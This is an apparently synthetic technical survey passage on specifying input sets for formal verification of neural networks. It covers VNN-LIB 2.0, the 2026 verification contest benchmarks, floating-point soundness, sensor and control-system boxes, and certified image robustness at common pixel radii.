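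A query can also declare several networks, or the same network twice, which makes it possible to express monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The query declares a second copy of f with input V and output W and requires X[0,0] ≤ V[0,0], and the verifier searches for a case where Y is larger than W. The pairs (X, V) that satisfy this inequality do not form a box, since the range of one depends on the other. Version 2.0 also allows constraints on values in hidden layers, and its grammar includes multiplication, so it can express the sum of squares that defines an l2 ball. The grammar has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers.

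The sources disagree about how much of the arithmetic in version 2.0 is new. Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 could not express linear constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that the two versions provide the same arithmetic operations. Both may be right in practice, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and the language was whatever a given tool could read. The workaround in the taxiing benchmark suggests that its designers could not count on tools to read linear constraints. Support is still uneven, and in the 2026 contest tools fell back on the version 1.0 file whenever they met a construct they couldn't read.

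### What the 2026 benchmarks use

The 2026 contest shows which input sets researchers currently verify. Ladner and colleagues count 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, where an instance is one network with one specification and one time limit. The table groups them by input set, based on the benchmark descriptions. Some benchmarks would fit in more than one row.

| Input set | Benchmarks (instances) | Total |
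|---|---|---|
| Pixel balls with a stated size | ViT (200), Challenging Certified Training (60), traffic signs (45), VGGNet16 (18) | 323 |
| Images, no radius stated | CIFAR100 (200), TinyImageNet (200), CORA (180), Yolo (72) | 652 |
| Physical and operating ranges | NN4Sys (194), ACAS Xu (186), power grid (69), Collins remaining life (62) | 511 |
| Latent boxes, over the inputs of an image generator | dist_shift (72), LinearizeNN, the taxiing benchmark (60), cGAN (21) | 153 |
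| Embedding boxes | safeNLP (1,080) | 1,080 |
| Boxes around transformed images | MetaRoom (100) | 100 |
| Whole state spaces | cersyve (12) | 12 |
| Not a box | LSNC-ReLU (80) | 80 |
| Synthetic tests of verifiers | SAT ReLU (100), SoundnessBench (60), TLL Verify Bench (32) | 192 |
| Mixed, reused from earlier contests | Relusplitter (120) | 120 |
| No description | malbeware (150), adaptive cruise control (50), isomorphic ACAS Xu (50), monotonic ACAS Xu (50), smart_turn (50), CCTSDB Yolo (39), Collins Aerospace (6) | 395 |

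The largest group by far is safeNLP, whose boxes enclose the embeddings of reworded sentences. Its 1,080 instances make up 30% of the total but have little weight in the ranking. The organisers scale every benchmark to a maximum of 100 points, so together these instances count as much as the 12 in cersyve.

Only 323 instances are pixel balls of a stated size, although pixel balls are the usual textbook example. These instances differ a lot in how many values they change. The ViT benchmark always changes all 3,072 values of an image by up to 1/255, while the VGGNet16 specifications range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and their proposer picked the pixels at random. The four image benchmarks in the second row probably use pixel balls too, but their descriptions give no radius, and two of them refer to the 2022 contest report for details. These four benchmarks, SoundnessBench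 and the seven benchmarks without any description contain 1,107 instances, or 31%, for which a reader has to open the specification files to find out what was proved.

The ranges in the third row cover quantities that have a meaning outside the network, though not always a physical one. NN4Sys includes networks that predict where a database stores a record, and some of its specifications require every key in an interval to map to a given interval of positions. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, as seen from another car, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The box covers small ranges of the requested distance and of four numbers that control the scene. To satisfy the property, the estimate must stay in a slightly wider range around the same distance.

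The networks in cersyve are safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. A certificate has to hold in every state, so the box spans the whole state space and there is little to decide about its placement. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable. Its input sets are rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a function that should decrease as the drone settles. A verifier designed for boxes can handle such a ring if the network also outputs V(x). The specification then puts a box around x and adds the two limits on V as output constraints.

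Of the 30 benchmarks, 25 already appear in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Four of the five new ones are written only in VNN-LIB 2.0, including the monotonic and isomorphic versions of ACAS Xu. Their names suggest that they compare two inputs or two networks, which version 1.0 could not express directly.

### Counterexamples at the edge of the box

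The 2026 contest dropped the tolerance on input bounds, and a toy network from Katz and colleagues, which returns its input unchanged, shows why. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 0.4 and the property to verify is that the output is at most 0.4. The property is true, but a tolerance t on the input bound also allows the input 0.4 + t, whose output exceeds 0.4.

Under the new rule, the organisers ran the network on each submitted input that lay inside the box, using a fixed software environment on an ordinary processor, and checked the output. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct. If it did so only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output constraints, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not overrule another tool's proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so these checks can affect the ranking.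 Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because a counterexample very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on how the reference software rounds.

Tool developers need to take some care with exact input bounds. The number 0.1 has no exact 32-bit representation, and the nearest 32-bit number is slightly larger. If an upper bound is 0.1 and the worst input lies exactly on it, a tool that rounds to the nearest number returns a point outside the box. The tool has to round inward instead. Whoever writes the specification has to round outward, as in the query above, so that the box contains everything it should.

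### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, for which the order of additions makes no difference, but on a computer it can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, because the next number the format can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. In 64-bit arithmetic, it is 1 in either order.

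*No Soundness in the Real World* uses this for an attack. The paper gives a network for MNIST digits an extra unit that computes such a sum, and the result switches the network between normal and wrong predictions. One version classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions switch depending on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images the computer processes at once. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, one network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten.

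The paper ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them. All passed on the easiest order-detecting network, because their bounds happened to include the wrong result. All failed on the network that detects precision and on the hardest order-detecting network. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the paper tried, so the failure there concerns what could happen if the additions were done in another order.

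To build these networks, an attacker must control the weights and know something about the computer that will run them. The experiments do not measure how often proofs fail for networks trained in good faith. In those networks, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof is most likely to fail when two class scores are nearly equal somewhere in the box. Such cases exist. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties proved over the real numbers. They also mention the reverse problem, where a real-number verifier finds a counterexample that disappears when the actual program runs.

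The specification can require the correct class to win by a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. This doesn't help for a network with weights as large as 2²⁴, because its rounding errors can be as large as its scores. A more thorough approach is to make the computer always add in the same order and have the verifier follow that order. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic then bounds the deployed result, provided the verifier also uses the same number format and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The ONNX file does not record the order, so the engineer has to get it from the software that runs the network. Another option is to use integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where the order of additions matters less and the rounding error has a known limit.

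VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption visible. A query that declares its inputs as float32 refers to the floating-point network, while one that declares them as real lets the verifier reason about real numbers. Roy and colleagues define the real declaration as an explicit acknowledgement that the result may be unsound for the program that runs.

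## Sensor readings and physical states: setting the widths

A box is most realistic when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities that can vary independently, such as the distance between two aircraft and the speed of each. Each input then has a lower and an upper limit that someone can justify, and any combination of values within those limits can occur, including the corners, where every input is at one of its limits.

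Comparing inputs two at a time can miss an impossible corner of the box. Suppose three generators can each supply 0 to 100 megawatts but share a line that carries at most 200. Every pair of values is possible, because any two generators can run at full power, but all three can't do so together. Correlation between inputs doesn't by itself make a box unrealistic. Fast aircraft usually fly high, but if a slow one sometimes does too, the specification has to include that combination.

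The limits on each input can come from physics, from the scenario in the specification or from the instrument. A network receives readings instead of true values, so the box has to allow for measurement error. If the true value lies between a and b and the sensor is off by at most e, the readings lie between a − e and b + e. For example, if a distance sensor can be wrong by up to 50 feet, a property about intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away needs a side from 1,450 to 1,850 feet. If the noise is random and has no hard limit, there is no such e, and any box will leave out some readings.

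If bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, an intruder almost directly behind may have a bearing of 178 or −178. A single interval containing both also contains 0, which is straight ahead, so the specification needs two boxes, one at each end of the scale.

### Two aircraft: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, comes close to the ideal case. Its 45 small networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five of the seven quantities that describe an encounter as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The other two quantities are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The developers restricted these to a fixed list of values and trained one network for each combination,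 so no box contains an advisory halfway between "weak left" and "strong right".

Every corner of the box for an approaching intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away is an encounter that could happen, because an intruder 1,500 feet away can fly as fast as one at 1,800, and its speed doesn't limit the other aircraft's. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested outputs "clear of conflict" anywhere in this box.

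When every point of a box can occur, an engineer has to take each counterexample seriously, although the fault may lie in the property rather than the network. One property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but judged them acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample to a different property exposed a real error, in which one network disagreed with the lookup table when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

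The 2026 contest described by Ladner and colleagues checked four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Three tools settled every instance within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. In 2017, proving a single property for 41 networks took about four and a half days in total. Computing time is therefore no longer a reason to make these boxes narrower than the situation requires.

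### State spaces, database keys and worn parts

In the cersyve benchmark, the box spans the whole state space, and safety certificates mark each state of a control system as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints and that the controller never moves the system from a state marked safe to one marked unsafe. The benchmark builds the controller and the system's equations of motion into a single network so that the verifier has only one network to check.

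The box can be wide here because both conditions apply only to states that the certificate marks as safe. A physically impossible state does no harm if the certificate marks it as unsafe. The box's outer limits matter more because, if the safe states reach its edge, a single step can take the system outside, where nobody has checked the certificate. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six violations.

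Some inputs that aren't physical still have clear limits. In the NN4Sys benchmark, two networks predict where a database stores a record, four estimate how many records a query will return, and five choose the picture quality of streaming video. A box over a single database key is an interval, so it can't contain an impossible combination of values. But if a video streaming network receives the size of the last video segment, its download time and the download speed, any two of these determine the third, so almost every point in a box over all three is impossible.

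α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances in 2026. The proofs for the database index apply to a simplified version, however. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original index uses a tree of networks in which the first chooses the next, and the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree because verifiers could not handle the switch.

In the remaining-life benchmark from Collins Aerospace, the inputs are 400 to 800 sensor measurements taken at successive times. The robustness properties change 2 to 16 of them by 5% to 40%, but a percentage needs a reference value. If that value is the reading itself, the width depends on the units. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvin, so a 5% change is 1 degree if the reading is in Celsius and almost 15 degrees if it is in kelvin. Setting the width as a percentage of the sensor's full range, or as an error in physical units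 from its data sheet, avoids this problem.

A box over 16 readings also lets each reading vary independently, which suits isolated glitches. A sensor that has drifted shifts all its readings in the same direction, so the box includes many series that drift could not produce, such as one that jumps up and down by 40% between measurements. Seven tools settled all 62 instances of the benchmark in 2026, proving 45 and finding violations in 17.

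### A power grid with impossible loads

A box suits the ml4acopf benchmark less well. Its networks predict solutions to optimal power flow, the standard problem of planning how to run generators to meet demand within the grid's limits. The inputs are between 22 and 402 numbers that give the active and reactive loads at different places. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. A second part of the network calculates how far the prediction violates the power balance and the limits on lines, generators and voltages.

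The benchmark paper doesn't specify where its changes to the load depart from physical laws, but one likely reason is that the same equipment draws both active and reactive power. Suppose a factory draws 10 megawatts of active power and 4 megavars of reactive power, and the box allows each to vary by 10%. The box then includes 11 megawatts with 3.6 megavars, although switching on more of the same motors would raise both.

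The proposers centred the box on a load that they knew had a valid solution, but other loads in the box may not have one. If the demand at some corner is more than the lines can carry, no prediction can satisfy the constraints, so a counterexample there reflects the grid's limits more than a fault in the network.

α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances in 2026, with 62 proofs and 6 violations. For each violation, an engineer would have to check whether the load can occur and whether the grid has any valid solution for it.

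### Two sensors that measure the same quantity

A small example shows how much of a box can be impossible. Two sensors measure the same quantity q, which lies between 0 and 10, and each is off by at most 0.5:

r₁ = q + e₁, r₂ = q + e₂, with |e₁| ≤ 0.5 and |e₂| ≤ 0.5.

Each reading lies between −0.5 and 10.5, so the bounding box of the possible pairs is a square with side 11 and area 121. But two readings of the same q differ by at most 1, which rules out two right-angled triangles in opposite corners of the square, each with two sides of length 10 and an area of 50. The remaining diagonal band has an area of 21, about 17% of the box. This share falls quickly with more sensors. For n sensors, the possible readings fill a volume of 10n + 1 in a box of volume 11ⁿ, which is 2.3% for three sensors and 0.03% for five.

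As with any bounding box, a proof over the square also covers the band, but a counterexample may lie outside the band. Suppose the network raises an alarm whenever the readings differ by more than 2, and the property requires that it never raises one. The property is true for working sensors, but a verifier that checks the whole square will return a point such as (9, 2), where the alarm is correct. An engineer can see that these readings differ by 7 and that no value of q produces them. Dismissing this point does not prove the property for the readings that can occur, because the verifier has not ruled out another counterexample inside the band.

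The engineer can reduce the excess by dividing the range of q into smaller intervals. If q lies between 0 and 1, both readings lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and a square of area 4 contains them. Ten such squares along the diagonal cover every possible pair. Together they cover an area of 31, and possible readings make up 68% of it. With a hundred smaller squares, the share rises to 95%. Adding the linear constraint −1 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ 1 removes the excess, but then the input set is no longer a box.

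The full square is the right choice if a sensor can fail. A broken sensor may report 2 while q is 9, and an attacker who controls both sensors can produce any pair. The specification then has to define what the network should do when the readings contradict each other, and "never raise an alarm" is probably the wrong requirement.

Inputs can also depend on each other because of how a designer chose them. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, a summary of a contest for verifying neural network controllers, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a cruise controller that receives a car's own speed and its speed relative to the car ahead. The car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the car ahead independently starts at a speed between 32 and 32.2. The relative speed therefore lies between 1.8 and 2.2, but a box over the network's inputs would also allow an own speed of 30.2 with a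 relative speed of 2.2, which requires the car ahead to travel at 32.4. The contest therefore puts the box on the positions and speeds of the two cars, which determine the controller's inputs.

### When the network influences its next input

A proof about ACAS Xu covers a single advisory. Showing that two aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which follows the network and the aircraft together over time. The tool starts with a box of initial states and bounds the network's output over that box. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system can reach by the next control step, and repeats the process from that enclosure. Any unreachable states in one enclosure carry over into the next calculation, so the excess can grow at every step.

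One of the contest's benchmarks, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, shows how fast this can happen. If the weight has no effect, the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂ follow

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁,

where the dot stands for the rate of change. The point (x₁, x₂) then moves around a circle at one radian per second, and a square of starting states turns without growing. But the bounding box of a square that has turned by one radian is wider than the square by a factor of cos 1 + sin 1, or about 1.38. If a tool replaces the set with its bounding box once a second, the width grows by a factor of more than 600 in 20 seconds. The half-width of 0.05 in the benchmark would become about 32, while the specification requires both values to stay between −2 and 2.

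Closed-loop tools therefore use more flexible descriptions than boxes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for example, represent the system's motion with polynomials plus an error interval, which lets them track how position and speed depend on each other. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a kind of set with curved sides. Some excess remains, and in the 2026 contest the tools often had to split the starting box or make it smaller. The table shows some of Sasaki and colleagues' results, with the share of the original box that each proof covers.

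| Task | Tool | Starting box | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | split into 240 boxes | 100% | 66 s |
| Quadrotor | CORA | full size | 100% | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | split into 1,024 boxes | 100% | 58 min |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | six sides cut to 1% | 0.0000000001% | 10 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | split into 640 boxes | 100% | 135 s |
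| Same robot, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | split into 25 boxes | 100% | 22 s |
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | two speed ranges halved | 25% | 7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | CORA | four sides cut to 40% | 2.6% | 227 s |

Unlike splitting the box, shrinking it changes the claim being verified. JuliaReach's proof for the quadrotor covers only starting positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero, while the benchmark specifies 0.4. CORA proved that the controller is safe for the full box, so JuliaReach only lacked the precision to show it. Training can also make verification faster. CORA verified the robot's robust controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, in 2 seconds, compared with 412 for the standard one.

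No tool proved the docking property for the full starting box. In simulations the spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's enclosures "explode" over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. The width of the box probably contributes too. At the corner nearest the target, the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest starting speed is about 0.396, so even a small overestimate in the first enclosure exceeds the limit. After JuliaReach halved the range of speeds, the fastest starting speed was 0.198, which left room for overestimation.

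A corner of the box can also be used to show that a property fails. For an airplane controller, JuliaReach found a violation by starting at the corner where three velocities and three angles all have their highest values. CROWN-Reach did the same for a double pendulum, with both angles and both angular speeds at their upper limits.

Sometimes the starting box makes the property impossible to satisfy. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that an advisory allows, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the property for the two slower descents and find violations for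 the two faster ones. At 28.5 feet per second, no advice could have prevented a violation. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, so even a pilot who starts 133 feet above the other aircraft and pulls up that hard at once is only 97.5 feet above it after two seconds.

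## Images: what a per-pixel radius covers and misses

An engineer can look up how far a pressure sensor may be off, but no data sheet gives lower and upper limits for a pixel in a photograph. A pixel's value depends on the light, the camera and the exact position of the object, and neighbouring pixels usually change together. Most image specifications leave out these effects and use an l-infinity ball around each test image, with the same radius for every pixel, usually 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255.

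### Where the radii come from

A radius of 1/255 lets each colour value move by one level of an 8-bit file. The precision argument of Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't cover a radius of 8/255, which rests instead on the judgement that people hardly notice when each value changes by 3% of its range.

Papers use these radii today mainly because earlier papers did. Gowal and colleagues reported results at all three in 2018. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the same three to align with recent literature. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) takes its radii from the verification contest. Neither of the two later papers relates the radius to a camera or an attacker.

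Larger images usually get smaller radii, but a smaller radius is not always a milder test. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of a fixed radius grows with the number of inputs. At a radius of 2/255, the output for a CIFAR-10 photograph changes by about 24 times the average size of a weight. TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, has four times as many values per image, so even at 1/255 the output changes by about 48 times the average size of a weight, twice the CIFAR-10 figure.

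### What the box contains

A box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 photograph contains up to 17³⁰⁷² different 8-bit images, a number with 3,780 digits. They include every pattern of changes that small, even those nobody has thought of. Blending in any other photograph at 3% strength, dimming the picture by 3%, or moving all its values 6% closer to mid-grey gives an image that is still in the box.

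Ordinary changes are often larger than this. A cloud in front of the sun dims a scene by far more than 3%. Whether camera noise fits inside the box depends on its strength. If each value independently receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels, about 82% of the noisy copies lie inside the box. With a standard deviation of 4 levels, about 95% of the individual values still stay within 8 levels of the original, but the chance that all 3,072 do is around 1 in 10⁶². A proof at 8/255 therefore covers almost none of these noisier copies, although they may look much like the original.

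### What researchers can prove in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list six convolutional networks that one of the organisers trained for the 2026 verification contest. All six use the common seven-layer design CNN-7 or a wider version of it. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

The table adds two methods from a comparison by Melis and colleagues. Their own method, AD-CERT, trains a network to imitate a second network under attack while keeping its interval bounds small. SortNet is an older design without ReLU units. The last row comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). Its method, CC-Dist, also trains one network to imitate another.

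| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Contest, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| | Contest, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Contest, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| | Contest, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
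| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Contest, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| | Contest, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

These numbers are low for practical use. At 8/255, the contest's CNN-7 classifies 5,719 of 10,000 unaltered photographs correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 3,549 of these and ran out of time on at most 134, so at least 2,036 have a counterexample in their box. MNIST is much easier, and AD-CERT reaches a certified accuracy there of 98.53% at a radius of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3.

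The 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues correspond to certified accuracies of 50.0% at 2/255 and 32.0% at 8/255. Since then, certified accuracy has risen by 16 points at 2/255, but by less than 4 points at 8/255 for ReLU networks. Plain interval-bound training in a modern implementation reaches 35.28% at 8/255, about half a point below AD-CERT.

Differences of half a percentage point mean little, since De Palma trained each CIFAR-10 network six times and the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist at 8/255 is 35.05% ± 0.50. He also says he tuned his settings on the evaluation images, as earlier papers had done. That makes comparisons between methods fairer, but all the figures are probably slightly too high for new images.

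SortNet's lead over the other networks at 8/255 is large enough to matter. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, which here means that no output score can change by more than the largest change to any input. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the correct class's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε. The prediction is therefore provably robust if the correct class scores more than 2ε above every rival, and checking this takes a single run of the network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. But SortNet does worse than the other networks at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so its design is not a general solution.

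### Surviving an attack and having a proof

Certified accuracy can be low because the network isn't robust or because the verifier can't prove that it is. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy almost 6 points below that of the narrow one, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the wide network's images, compared with 6.58% for the narrow one. The true share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrow one, so the wide network may well be more robust.

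The gap is much larger for networks trained only on attacks. This technique, adversarial training, repeatedly searches each training image's box for a harmful point and trains the network on it. One of De Palma's networks correctly classified 88.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at 2/255. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. A second network, which learned from the first and was also trained to keep its bounds small, correctly classified 81.55% of unaltered images and 70.71% under AutoAttack. The verifier proved robustness for 64.4% of the first 500.

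A provable network's standard accuracy is about 7 points lower at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255 (55.13% compared with 78.16%). Someone who needs a network to withstand known attacks but doesn't need a proof will usually do better with adversarial training.

Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 0% for all their adversarially trained networks, but they measured it on only the first ten images for each network, which is too few to be conclusive. De Palma's adversarially trained network for TinyImageNet reached 17.4% on 500 images, so adversarial training doesn't always make a proof impossible.

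Better verifiers would help less for networks trained with bounds. With AD-CERT's network at 8/255, AutoAttack fails on 36.69% of the images, and 35.84% are verified as robust. Even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points, so a larger gain would require a different network.

### When the object moves

A small movement of the object takes an image out of the box. If a sharp edge between a black and a white area moves by one pixel, some values change from 0 to 255, which is about 32 times the radius of 8/255. Each pixel records roughly the average brightness over its area, so moving the edge by a tenth of a pixel changes a value by about a tenth of the full range, which is still outside the box. The box allows a movement of about 1/32 of a pixel, or 4 millimetres for a car 4 metres long that fills the width of a 32-pixel image.

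Rotation has the same effect. Rotating such an image by only 0.11 degrees moves an edge near the border, 16 pixels from the centre, by 1/32 of a pixel.

A larger radius doesn't solve this. Covering a full one-pixel movement of a black-and-white edge takes a radius of 1, and that box contains every possible image. Even at radius 0.5, all the boxes contain the same uniformly grey image, because every image lies within 0.5 of it. The network can give that grey image only one class, so images of two different classes can't both be robust. By the same argument, two images of different classes that lie a distance d apart can't both be robust at a radius of d/2 or more.

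Natural variation between photographs of the same thing is larger still. One sign of this is that Geng and colleagues found that boxes around training images covered none of the MNIST test images. Such variation can also lower a network's accuracy, as it did in the traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its proposers trained networks on German signs and tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones, keeping only the classes that the countries share. The most accurate network classified 96.45% of the German signs correctly, 88.17% of the Belgian and 81.50% of the Chinese. These networks had no special training for robustness, so the figures may not apply to certified networks. But a box around a German photograph will hardly ever contain a photograph of a Chinese sign, so proving that a network classifies everything in the box correctly could not have ruled out these errors.

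### When the right answer changes inside the box

If a box contains an image that really shows something else, a local robustness property asks for a mistake.

On MNIST this happens at radii that researchers routinely use. At radius 0.3, an attacker can draw a new stroke of brightness 0.3 on the black background and fade an old white one to 0.7. At 0.4 the two strokes have brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, and a person may be unable to tell which belongs to the original digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits in this way so that human labellers chose a new class. Networks with robustness proofs kept the old class, so they were wrong even though the proofs were correct. A certified accuracy of 93.98% at radius 0.3 may therefore partly measure how well a network ignores strokes that people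 can see.

Afzal and colleagues looked for a related problem at much smaller radii. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's answer for it. In one example, the original digit is a 0 that also looks like a 6, and the verifier returns a counterexample that the network classifies as a 6. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three networks per dataset. The radii were 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 (just under 8/255) for CIFAR-10.

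An expert could not review thousands of counterexamples, so nine other classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10 replaced the expert. A class counted as acceptable if about 30% of the classifiers chose it. The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, which match the counts for a single network on each dataset at radius 0.03. Across all the networks and radii in the paper's tables, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

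Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples classified as false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 classified as real errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%. The paper gives 12.86%, which is inconsistent with its figure of 88.63% for real errors. For CIFAR-10, the hand check found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%. The classifiers had identified fewer than half of the false positives on MNIST and fewer than a quarter on CIFAR-10.

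At such small radii, the change itself probably seldom makes a digit ambiguous. A digit that looks like both a 0 and a 6 after a 3% change most likely looked like both before. Geng and colleagues show an unaltered MNIST test image labeled 7 that satisfies their verified criterion for the digit 1, and they take it as a sign that the data can be imperfect.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a weaker property, which lets the network choose any class that the other classifiers accept for the original image. With it, the share of false positives on the MNIST network fell to 3.2%. They conclude that the usual property can be too conservative and can prevent a verifier from declaring a trustworthy network trustworthy.

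The reported counts suggest that this is rare. Under the weaker property, the number of proved images rose only from 294 to 307. Real errors rose from 616 to 660, because for many images where the verifier had first returned an unconvincing counterexample, it now found a different one that was a clear mistake. The weaker property also carries a risk, since the other classifiers can be wrong. More than a quarter of the answers they had accepted on this network were real errors, according to the hand check.

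The radius matters most in an image specification. At 8/255, it is reasonable to keep the usual property and look at the counterexamples for doubtful images. At 0.3 on MNIST, a person should first check whether the most extreme images in the box still show the same digit.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

A network that withstands small changes to every pixel might also withstand other changes, such as a large change to a few pixels. A linear model shows what a proof guarantees in this case. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by M, and a change δ to the image turns this lead into M + c·δ. By the formulas given earlier for the minimum of a linear function, the lead stays positive up to these radii:

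l-infinity radius = M/‖c‖₁ and l2 radius = M/‖c‖₂.

Two such classifiers can have the same l-infinity radius of 8/255 but very different l2 radii. Suppose the first gives all 3,072 values equally large weights. Then ‖c‖₁ is √3072 times as large as ‖c‖₂, and the l2 radius is about 1.74. No change to a single pixel value, even from black to white, can change its classification. If the second uses only one value, the two norms are equal and the l2 radius is only 0.031. Changing that value by 9/255 is enough to change its classification.

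Both classifiers have the same certified l-infinity radius, but their l2 radii differ by a factor of 55. A proof over the box guarantees only the smaller l2 radius. Training for the box may favour the second kind of classifier, because it rewards a small ‖c‖₁ for a given lead. In a linear model, the easiest way to get that is to put most of the weight on the few pixels that separate the classes best. Real networks are not linear, so the same effect may not appear in them and would have to be tested.

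The guarantee doesn't help when an edge moves. The largest pixel change is then 32 times the radius, so the formula allows the lead to fall by up to 32M. The actual fall may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show whether it is.

Researchers who want guarantees for other changes generally use other methods. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. De Palma notes that it is most effective for l2 changes. Methods that limit how fast a network's output can change are also most effective for l2 changes. An l2 ball is still a set of arbitrary changes to pixel values around one image, so it differs much less from a per-pixel radius than rotation or fog does.

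### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to the usual threat model in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that few real attackers have to limit themselves to tiny changes to an image that someone else has chosen. In the same year, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that distances such as l-infinity are a poor measure of whether two images look alike to people. Two images can look alike but be far apart by such a measure, as when an edge moves, or look different but be close together.

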